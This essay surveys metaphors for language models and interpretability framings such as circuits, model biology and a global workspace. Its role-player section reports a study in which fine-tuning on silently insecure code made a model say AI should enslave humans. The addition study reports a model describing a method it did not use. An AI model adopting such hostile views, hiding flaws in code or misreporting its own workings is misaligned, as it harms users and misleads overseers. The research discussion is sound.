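The claim about meaning is useful to people who use chatbots. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it had for breakfast, and it replies that it had orange juice and cereal. The reply is fluent, but there was no breakfast. If she thinks of the chatbot as a parrot, she won't believe the reply, and she will also want evidence when a chatbot tells her that it has double-checked a figure.

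Bender still makes this claim in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. The new systems are more complex, she writes, but "are also only manipulating linguistic form". In her view, people make sense of a sentence by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, so they have to imagine a mind behind the text. They do this by reflex, even when no mind is there. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, expected anyone who saw the rules to realise the program understood nothing, and was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

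Bender and Alexander Koller earlier illustrated the claim with an octopus. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) retell the story in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. The octopus listens to messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It can keep up a chat, but it fails when a good answer depends on connecting the words to things it can't observe.

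Freire and colleagues point out that the argument works only on theories that tie meaning to the outside world and to speakers' intentions. A rival theory, distributional semantics, holds that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which are what a language model learns. Models may also learn about more than words. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered the record, its predictions changed. Freire and colleagues don't think such findings settle whether a model understands anything, partly because the Othello model acquired its record by predicting symbols and not by acting in the world.

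The claim about performance is easier to test, and it has done badly. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, compares two versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The version with 13 billion weights had a loss of 1.97, and the one with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73. To turn a loss back into a probability, one reverses the logarithm:

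e^(−1.97) ≈ 0.14 and e^(−1.73) ≈ 0.177

The larger model gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 17.7%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. But it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. Nobody who thought of the models as two parrots, one slightly better at imitation, would have expected such a large difference in subtraction.

More recent results are even harder to reconcile with the parrot metaphor. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that large AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics. They also write complex code. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so nobody can win a medal by reciting old solutions, and a program made of plausible fragments will usually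 fail when run.

Mitchell also describes failures that look more parrot-like. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A system that had only learned that "but 5 of them" tends to come before a subtraction would answer 185. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems, although those results are from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer models.

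Bender responds to these successes by arguing that people infer abilities such as "reasoning" from scores on finite sets of test questions, without a theory of how the system produces its answers. The system may be modelling which word forms go together while the testers interpret this as reasoning. This is a reasonable warning about test scores, but it has less force against a proof or a program, because a mathematician can check a proof without deciding what the system meant by it. For the same reason, a correct proof doesn't refute the claim about meaning, just as a correct sum doesn't show that a pocket calculator knows what numbers are. One can accept both the claim about meaning and the mathematics of 2026, but the parrot metaphor is no longer a sensible way to guess which problems a model will fail to solve.

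### Compression

Chiang's blurry JPEG has a part that is literally true. Anyone with a program that predicts text can use it to shorten text. If the program gives the next token a probability p, the ideal code for that token has a length of

−log₂ p bits

A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The procedure is as follows:

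1. The sender and the receiver each have an identical copy of the model.
2. Both copies compute the probabilities of the next token from the text so far.
3. The sender transmits the code for the actual token, which is short if the model thought the token likely and long if it did not.
4. The receiver's copy has produced the same probabilities, so he can work out which token the code stands for. Both add it to the text and go on to the next one.

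If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.20 after "The cat sat on the", the sender can transmit "mat" in about 2.3 bits. Fractions of a bit are possible because in practice one code covers many tokens together. If the sender and receiver had instead numbered the tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary, each token would have taken about 15.6 bits.

The loss that training reduces is this same code length in other units, so a model that predicts text better can literally encode it in fewer bits. Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. For Barak's two versions of GPT-3, this comes to about 2.84 and 2.50 bits per token, so the larger one could encode a text of 1,000 tokens in about 2,500 bits, compared with about 2,840 for the smaller one.

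But this kind of compression loses nothing, since the receiver recovers every word. The Hutter Prize, which Chiang describes in his essay, rewards people for shrinking a one-gigabyte snapshot of Wikipedia without losing a character. The zip format reduces the snapshot to about 300 megabytes, and the best entry when Chiang wrote had reached 115.

A chatbot is different because its developers have kept the model, which is the rule in terms of description length, but discarded the codes, which are the corrections. Where the rule doesn't determine the answer, the chatbot produces something probable.

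Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG explains fabricated facts well, but some answers are clearly not degraded copies of stored text. Chiang says that a user will never get an exact match from the model, but a model can usually recite a passage that appears on thousands of web pages, such as the opening of the Declaration of Independence. A JPEG, by contrast, doesn't keep the most famous face in a crowd perfectly sharp. Sums are a bigger problem for the comparison. Chiang himself notes that hardly any web pages contain "245 + 821", so GPT-3 had no original to copy for most of the sums it got right.

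Chiang argued that GPT-3 had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. It was almost always right with two-digit numbers but only 10% of the time with five-digit ones, apparently because it did not carry the 1. But his own example of the million sums implies that a model that compresses better might find a rule and suddenly get far more sums right, whereas the JPEG comparison suggests only gradual improvement. Compared with a smaller version, the larger GPT-3 shortened its text by about 12% and nearly always succeeded at three-digit subtraction, which the smaller one failed at. This fits the idea of compression in general much better than the JPEG comparison.

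The choice between these metaphors can matter in court. LawAI describes lawsuits in which artists accused the makers of image generators of selling a collage tool that contains compressed copies of the artists' pictures. Opponents replied that the programs store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.

Chiang also made the falsifiable prediction that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text written by language models out of the training data for GPT-4, its next model. He reasoned that training on such text would make a model worse, just as resaving a JPEG makes the image worse each time. OpenAI has not published enough about that data for outsiders to check. Other evidence on whether such text harms models is mixed. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation trains indiscriminately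 on text from the one before, first losing the rarer kinds of text. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller models much better at mathematics by training them on selected answers from a larger one.

Barak's example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, suggests why. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then surpassed human players by playing against itself. A later version needed no human games. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program gets new information from every game, whereas a photocopier gets none from copying its own copies. Developers can likewise discard wrong answers to a mathematics problem before training on the rest. Chiang's comparison seems to hold for text that nobody has checked and to fail where something outside the model can check it. He had said that the comparison would no longer apply once models produced output as good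 as their input, and that has happened in some subjects.

### The role-player

A third metaphor treats the model as an improvising actor. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed it in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), and Mitchell discusses it on the podcast Many Minds (2026). The conversation so far is the scene, and the character the text implies, such as a helpful assistant or a rude pirate, is the part. The model continues the text as that character would.

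Shanahan and colleagues make the idea precise with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object, say a teapot, and answers yes or no until the other player guesses it. A model can play the same game without having chosen anything. After each answer, many objects still fit, and it names one only when the user gives up. If the user asks the software to generate the last reply again, she may get a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a person with a teapot in mind will not expect this. (A model that writes private notes before it answers could settle on an object there, so the test needs one that does not.)

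The role-player metaphor also helps distinguish between kinds of false statement. A chatbot may say something untrue because it is making things up, because its training text was out of date, or because it is playing a character who lies. A user can partly tell these apart by generating the answer several times, since an invented date tends to vary, while one the model learned wrongly tends to stay the same.

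In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Another model was trained on equally insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the code to teach a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the bad behaviour.

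The parrot and compressed-file metaphors don't obviously explain why the two versions differ, since both learned the same code. If the model is a role-player, the two scripts call for different parts, because somebody who quietly hands over dangerous code is probably malicious, while somebody who writes it for a teacher is being helpful. This explanation is easy to give once the result is known, so it deserves less credit than a prediction would. But it agrees with a more general finding. Freire and colleagues cite work in which the values a model expresses depend heavily on how the prompt is worded, and other work suggesting that one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints.

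The role-play metaphor can mislead because a human actor has her own opinions and a life offstage. A reader may conclude that a language model likewise has a hidden self with its own plans behind the friendly assistant. Some people who warn about AI do conclude this and describe the model as an unseen actress. Shanahan and colleagues did not mean this, and the game of twenty questions does not support it, since it shows only that several continuations were possible. The metaphor can also make role-play sound harmless, although a chatbot that plays a thief can steal real money if it has access to someone's bank account.

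### Minds, brains and aliens

Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that a chatbot's design already suggests it is like a person, so most people don't need anyone else to suggest it. People use the chatbot in the same kind of window they use to text friends, and pulsing dots make its computation look like reflection. In January 2026, the opening screen of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, used its smallest type for the warning that Claude was an AI and could make mistakes.

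Comparing a language model to a mind can help people predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A user who tells a chatbot that she is nine years old can expect it to use shorter words, as a teacher would. She could not predict the reply from the model's billions of weights.

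The metaphor fails when someone uses it to infer one ability from another. A person who can solve Olympiad problems can also do primary-school arithmetic, so an examiner need not test both. Mitchell explains that AI systems lack this regularity, and that people call their mixture of excellent and surprisingly bad performance "jagged intelligence". As an extreme case, Barak mentions that anyone who gives a language model a multiple-choice question with the options A, B, C and D has to allow for the answer "Zygote".

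Thinking of the model as a brain leads to a different mistake. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', so some people expect an AI with a "brain" three times the size of ours to surpass us as much as we surpass chimpanzees. Barak objects that intelligence is not a single quantity. Even among top mathematicians, each can prove theorems that another can't. Many human abilities grew together during evolution, but he sees no reason why AI abilities should also grow together.

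People have also long compared minds to machines. Bender lists machines that scientists have used to explain the nervous system, including hydraulic machinery in the seventeenth century, a player piano in the nineteenth and telephone wiring in the twentieth. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the parrot metaphor by tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, calls it a bias to believe that human thought works like a language model. Two systems can produce similar sentences by very different processes, so the sentences alone can't justify the belief. He admits that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the bias is.

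People call the model an alien to prevent such mistakes. Mitchell quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that it was as if a space alien had suddenly appeared and could talk to us in an eerily human way. The comparison can keep readers from assuming that the model works like a person, but they can learn almost nothing else from it because nobody has met an alien. In Hesse's terms, nearly the whole analogy is neutral and likely to stay so. Barak makes the same point about the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that has become a popular image of a language model. He calls it a perfect metaphor for AI because no one knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can agree with it.

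### A library, a market or a bureaucracy

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues proposed in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, as Freire and colleagues summarise their view, and that people should stop looking for a mind in them. Like a library, a model gives people access to what others have written, and like a market or a bureaucracy, it transforms that information on a large scale. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, and a buyer can use it without knowing any of them. On this view, a chatbot's user draws on the knowledge of many writers in the same way.

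Mitchell explains that if models are like the printing press, they will transform society gradually. The comparison also changes which arguments seem natural. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted books by pointing out that he is allowed to read textbooks and use what he learns. Mitchell replies that this argument depends on thinking of the model as a person, and that nobody could make it for a library.

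Barak finds the view interesting but incomplete. People use ChatGPT as a tutor or to help them write code, and he doesn't see how a market resembles either. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, whom Freire and colleagues cite, objects to the library comparison in particular because a model can transform information and produce new combinations. A library also doesn't run programs or send emails, as AI agents do. Defenders can answer that they chose several sources for this reason, and that bureaucracies do act. But someone who wants a prediction then has to know which source to consult, as the medical students did with the rowing crew and the turnbuckle. She also can't use any of the sources to tell whether the chatbot's next answer is right. Predictions about gradual social change may prove correct, but it will take years to find out.

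### Metaphors and trust

A metaphor may change how people treat an AI system even if it teaches them nothing about it. In a 2020 study, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 participants work with a supposed AI system, which the researchers had described with a metaphor such as a toddler or an experienced professional. The replies actually came from a person who did not know which metaphor the participant had seen. Participants rated the system better, and were more willing to use it again, when the metaphor had suggested low competence. In a separate study, however, potential users were more eager to try a system whose metaphor suggested high competence.

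Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI. They gathered more than 12,000 responses over twelve months and found 20 dominant metaphors, ranging from tools to thieves. They then used language models to score how human, warm and competent each response made AI seem. Scores for human-likeness rose by 34% over the year, and scores for warmth rose by 41%. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in trust in AI and 18% of the variation in willingness to adopt it. That is a substantial link for a single open-ended question, but it doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

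The particular human qualities people have in mind also matter. Freire and colleagues report a study by Clara Colombatto and colleagues in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. These findings too are correlations. Another study they cite found that describing an AI system as an agent or as an instrument changed how people divided blame for harm it caused between the system and its makers.

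So and colleagues would like designers to use metaphors that make it obvious how language models differ from humans. One of their examples is the Stochastic Parrot, a feathered device that sits on the user's shoulder and speaks. They offer no evidence about whether people trust it less, and a talking bird could well be more endearing than a chat window.

None of these studies shows which metaphor is accurate. If a system deserves trust, a metaphor that lowers trust does harm. To judge a metaphor's effect, a researcher would have to compare how often people accept the system's right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones, as psychologists compare readers' judgments of their own understanding with their test scores.

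### Whether to stop using metaphors for AI

Barak thinks any article that says "AI is like X" will mislead the general public, because current AI systems are fundamentally new. He would accept the narrower claim that one aspect of AI is like X. He applies the same standard to his own metaphor, that a network learns as a human does. People usually learn best when easy lessons come before hard ones, so the metaphor suggests that training networks on easy examples first should help them a great deal. When he wrote, he had not seen a convincing demonstration that it did.

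Another objection is that people choose comparisons to suit conclusions they have already reached. Someone who is worried about AI may compare training it to raising a chimpanzee, which is charming when young but can maul its keeper when grown. Someone who isn't worried could compare it to raising a golden retriever. Each comparison shows that an outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Estimating how likely it is would require collecting all the relevant cases and counting how they turned out.

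Mitchell worries that metaphors direct research and law before anyone has tested them. Scientists who think of a model as an individual mind find it natural to give it an IQ test, although such tests are designed for people who have not memorised large parts of the internet. Programmers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Freire and colleagues describe how Mitchell revived an old warning that someone who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that the code understands.

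Defenders of these metaphors usually reply that people have no alternative while they lack a theory. LawAI doubts that anyone could keep analogies out of debates about AI policy, and points out that lawyers in particular reason by comparing new cases with old ones. Avoiding a metaphor can also do harm. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues condemned the comparison between people and machines, and LawAI reports that this held back Soviet research on thinking machines for decades. Even critics who recommend "straightforward extrapolation" from present trends use a metaphor, because they picture progress as a line that will continue in the same direction. Boyd would add that a metaphor can give researchers the terms in which to look for the missing theory.

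Both sides could accept Barak's narrower kind of statement because it is testable. The table applies four of the tests from the fever example to the metaphors for language models.

| Metaphor | Prediction | Intervention | Mapping | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stochastic parrot | right about invented experiences, wrong about new mathematics and code | little to say | clear | people confuse meaning with performance |
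| blurry JPEG | right about obscure facts, wrong about sums and famous passages | right about retraining on unchecked text, wrong about checked answers | clear | Chiang named one himself |
| role-player | right about twenty questions | fits the experiment with insecure code | clear for the part, not for the actor | needs a warning that there may be no hidden self |
| human mind | often right about tone, wrong about which abilities go together | right that plain instructions help | vague | users seldom hear them |
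| alien | almost none | none | none | nobody can say |
| cultural technology | about society, and too early to check | little to say about a single model | several sources, each partial | its defenders use one source to correct another |

The role-player metaphor works best, mainly because it leads to predictions that a user can check by regenerating an answer or changing the prompt. It doesn't predict how well the model will do at arithmetic, and the general idea of compression is a better guide there.

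The table omits the fifth test, which compares a metaphor with a literal explanation of the same length, because nobody seems to have run it. A researcher could tell one group that a chatbot is a blurry JPEG and another that it produces probable text and keeps few exact words from its training, then ask both groups to predict which of its answers are false. The literal explanation is short, easy to follow and correct about the breakfast, so the metaphors would have to outperform a strong alternative.

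## Describing the inside of a network as circuits, biology or a workspace

The parrot and JPEG metaphors describe a language model's output. Researchers who look inside a model find billions of numbers and no obvious parts, so they first have to decide what to count as a part. They have mostly borrowed their answers from other sciences, and each answer leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

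| Borrowed from | What it should match in the network | What researchers should find if it does |
|---|---|---|
| cells | features | units that keep their meaning from one text to the next and recur in other networks |
| electrical wiring | the weights between features | connections that show why a unit responds as it does |
| organisms shaped by evolution | the mechanisms that training leaves behind | working machinery that no engineer would have designed |
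| the brain's global workspace | a few patterns of activity that many parts of the network use | one change that alters many different answers but leaves routine work alone |

A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as a curve in a picture or the state of Texas.

### Cells and wiring

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) studied networks that name the objects in photographs. They claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights join these features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They compared these three claims to the cell theory that Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Schwann's first two claims are still accepted in modern biology, but his third, that cells form somewhat as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought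 strong claims were worth making even if one of theirs also proved wrong.

In one circuit, a unit that responds to cars gets its input from units that respond to windows and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom, and negative for windows at the bottom and wheels at the top. If the weights were +1 and −1, an upright car would give 1 + 1 = 2. An overturned car would give −2, which the unit's rule turns into zero. Someone who has read the weights can therefore predict how the unit will respond to a photograph of an overturned car before running the network.

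Researchers tested their account of how a network detects curves by writing the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand. The handwritten circuit behaved much like the trained one. If people can rebuild a mechanism from their explanation of it, the explanation is probably right, at least in outline. The word "circuit" is hardly a metaphor in cases like this. The connections carry numbers instead of electric current, but the diagram shows what affects what, as an electrician's diagram does.

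The comparison with cells is less exact, because a feature has no membrane to show where it ends. One unit in the same network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers think this happens because networks store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Two units can store three features if each feature is a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Measuring along the first direction gives 1 when only the first feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is, and the unit sets negative values to zero. This works well only if features are seldom active together, because when the first two are both active, the measurement gives 0.5 instead of 1.

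Unlike a cell, which a biologist can see under a microscope, a feature of a neural network has to be calculated, and different calculations may divide the same activity into different features.

### The biology of a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to whole organisms in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They think training resembles evolution, which follows simple principles but produces intricate bodies. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They still treat features as the counterpart of cells, but warn readers not to take this literally because nobody has settled exactly what a feature is.

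The study of addition in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" supports the comparison with evolution. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one group of features to estimate that the sum is near 92 and another to work out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, an explanation it had presumably learned from text that people wrote. The two-part method developed during training without an engineer designing it, and asking the model did not reveal it.

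Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in a replacement model rather than in Claude itself. They trained this more readable substitute to reproduce much of Claude's activity with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which active features strengthen or weaken others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed the method on a smaller model with 18 layers.

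In the best-known experiment, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model didn't wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

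The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Words in the middle of the line also changed, as one would expect if Claude had been writing towards a chosen ending. The same kind of change at other points in the poem did not affect the ending.

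The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. Some of the new lines did not rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote one ending in "verdant green". The test therefore shows that these features can determine how a line ends, but it is weaker evidence of how the model normally chooses a rhyme. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

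The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even then, the replacement model did not match Claude exactly, so they filled the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret. They also copied Claude's attention, the part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text, without explaining it. Some interventions required unnaturally strong changes to the model's features. For example, to make the model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym, they had to set the synonym features to six times their usual strength.

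The study of neural networks also lacks some of the properties that make biology informative. An anatomist's diagram of an animal's nerves stays correct whatever the animal is doing, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Researchers can look for the same features in another prompt's graph, but they have no single map of Claude.

### A workspace in the middle layers

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processes, which mostly work separately, and a shared workspace that lets them exchange information. A person can talk about and reason with information once it has entered this workspace, but she can keep her balance and recognise faces without using the workspace.

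Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activity would affect the tokens the model produces, now or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

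Averaging across texts identifies activity that tends to make a word available to the model in general, and leaves out activity that led to the word in only one text. This gives each token its own direction in the layer's activity. The J-space is the set of activity patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together.

In one experiment, the model completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider, but the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activity and left everything else the same. For example, 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed to 6.

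Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping one concept for another produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The result would mean less if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number.

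They also tested whether changing the answer required a swap in the J-space, or whether swapping any representation of the spider would work. They derived a representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer across 90 prompts.

| What they exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
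|---|---|
| the lens's own directions | 60% |
| the part inside the J-space | 61% |
| the part outside it | 28% |
| the part outside it, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the representation's variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the representation works mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space.

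A model should also be able to do routine work without its workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and its answer for the country's currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. This is the most informative result in the study, because if the replacement had simply confused the model about languages, it should have spoiled the Spanish as well.

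The evidence that many processes use the same contents is weaker. The researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in sixteen kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital or continent. The model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may use the wrong directions for them.

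### What the brain has and the model lacks

Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the workspace theory, to comment on the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They would naturally welcome finding their theory's central idea in a machine, but they also list several mismatches.

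The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep a thought active, whereas information passes through a language model's layers in one direction for each token. The model can make a longer loop only by writing a word and reading it back. According to workspace theory, the workspace also has neurons with long connections, but the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialised processes for a workspace to connect.

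The J-space's capacity is hard to compare with a person's. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at once, while people can hold three or four items in mind. But many of the 25 are related words, such as "whale" and "ocean" after the model has read "shark". When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words remained anywhere in the J-space at a time, and one or two in any single layer. The model can also look back at earlier text without losing anything, so it has less need to keep items active.

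In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, which the theory calls ignition. Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft of the study had not shown ignition. Gurnee's team then mixed the inputs for two countries in varying proportions. Activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, it was close to the pattern for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, but it doesn't show that unrelated ideas compete to enter the workspace, as they do in the brain.

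The commentators also suggested tests from human psychology. In one, the model read a passage that implied France, and then had to either name the country or avoid naming it. When the researchers removed "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model could still name the country but failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. People also seem to need conscious control to hold back an automatic response. The comparison with the brain led to an experiment that someone thinking only about layers and weights might well have missed.

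None of this shows that Claude has experiences. Gurnee and colleagues study whether information is available for report and reasoning, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. *J-Space*, an outside article that reproduces a small example on another model, also concludes that the study shows neither that the model has subjective experience nor that it lacks it. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once scientists understand the processing in enough detail, but many philosophers disagree. Readers know the word "workspace" from a theory of consciousness, so it can make the experiments seem to have settled this dispute.

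### Readings that survive when the learning is removed

A researcher who sees "spider" in a list of words may feel that she understands the network, but that feeling is unreliable. Three controls show how easily an interpretation can look right for the wrong reason.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. Most methods calculate them from the gradient of the answer with respect to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back. If the maps showed what the network had learned, they should have changed greatly. Maps from some methods did, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, still outlined the object after the researchers had randomised the upper layers. These maps looked much like the output of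 a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess at the labels of new images. Some methods still produced maps similar to those from a properly trained network. A doctor looking at such a map might have thought the network had found the right part of a scan.

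The second control tests sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of features, with only a few active at once. A person or another language model then describes each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to trained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as high on interpretability as those from the trained models.

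The structure of text itself probably explains much of this. Even a random network turns "cat" and "the" into different numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "cat". The label is correct, but it describes something the network never had to learn. Researchers therefore need to compare their scores with those from a random network, and to look for features too abstract to come straight from the words.

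For the third control, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined single units in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they collected the sentences that activated a unit most and looked for what those sentences had in common. They did this with four sets of sentences, including encyclopedia articles, books and questions. A unit could seem to stand for one clear idea in one set and a different idea in another.

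Suppose a unit responds equally to dates and prices. In a set of history articles, the ten sentences that activate it most will probably all contain dates, so a researcher will call it a date unit. If she had used shopping questions instead, she would have called it a price unit. Checking ten more history sentences would only make her more confident in the wrong label.

These controls count more against labels than against interventions. A network with random weights has no information about how many legs a spider has, so swapping one animal for another could not reliably change its answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee's team also compared their interventions with similar ones that should not work. They switched off the 1% of attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) that seemed to do most to spread the J-space's contents. The model then reported a concept they had planted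 in it 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

### A neuroscientist's view of a microchip

An intervention can work and still mislead researchers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

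Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by studying animals or people in whom it is damaged. Jonas and Kording tried the same method on a simulated microprocessor, removing its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not for others. A researcher who didn't know the chip's design might have wrongly concluded that one of these transistors was specifically for running Donkey Kong.

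No transistor in the chip is dedicated to a single game. The transistors carry out small operations, such as adding digits, and one game needed an operation that another did not. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function has nothing to do with brightness. Jonas and Kording found real patterns in the data, but their methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

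Language models pose a further problem because other components may take over when one is removed, as experiments have shown. But researchers can do more to a model than Jonas and Kording did to the chip. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a model produces a specific new answer, whereas disabling a transistor that Donkey Kong needs can stop the game but can't turn it into Pitfall.

The best way to guard against a false label is to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it. This is why the sixteen kinds of question matter, even though the success rate was only 40%. If a direction labelled "China" changed only the answers about capital cities, the label might be wrong, just as "Donkey Kong" was the wrong label for the transistor.

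### Whether human categories fit

Critics can accept all these measurements and still doubt the interpretation. The Jacobian lens can output only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, a limitation Gurnee and colleagues concede, so a researcher who uses it will always find words. The lens can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the model connects them. At some points its top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. The rest may contain distinctions that people have no words for.

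In 2026 papers discussed earlier, Bender warned about reading meaning into words by reflex, and Freire and colleagues warned about code named UNDERSTAND. Both warnings apply equally to a list of words from inside a network. The lens produced an example that is tempting to read meaning into when the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The bridge appeared in the J-space anyway, and the word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials. "Damn" never appeared when they told the model to think about the bridge.

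The word easily brings to mind somebody annoyed at having failed, and Dehaene and Naccache compare the finding to the way people monitor their own errors. The researchers who made the finding are more cautious, because they did not show that the failure causes the word to appear. The instruction to suppress a thought might be enough to produce the word, since people often write about failing to do this.

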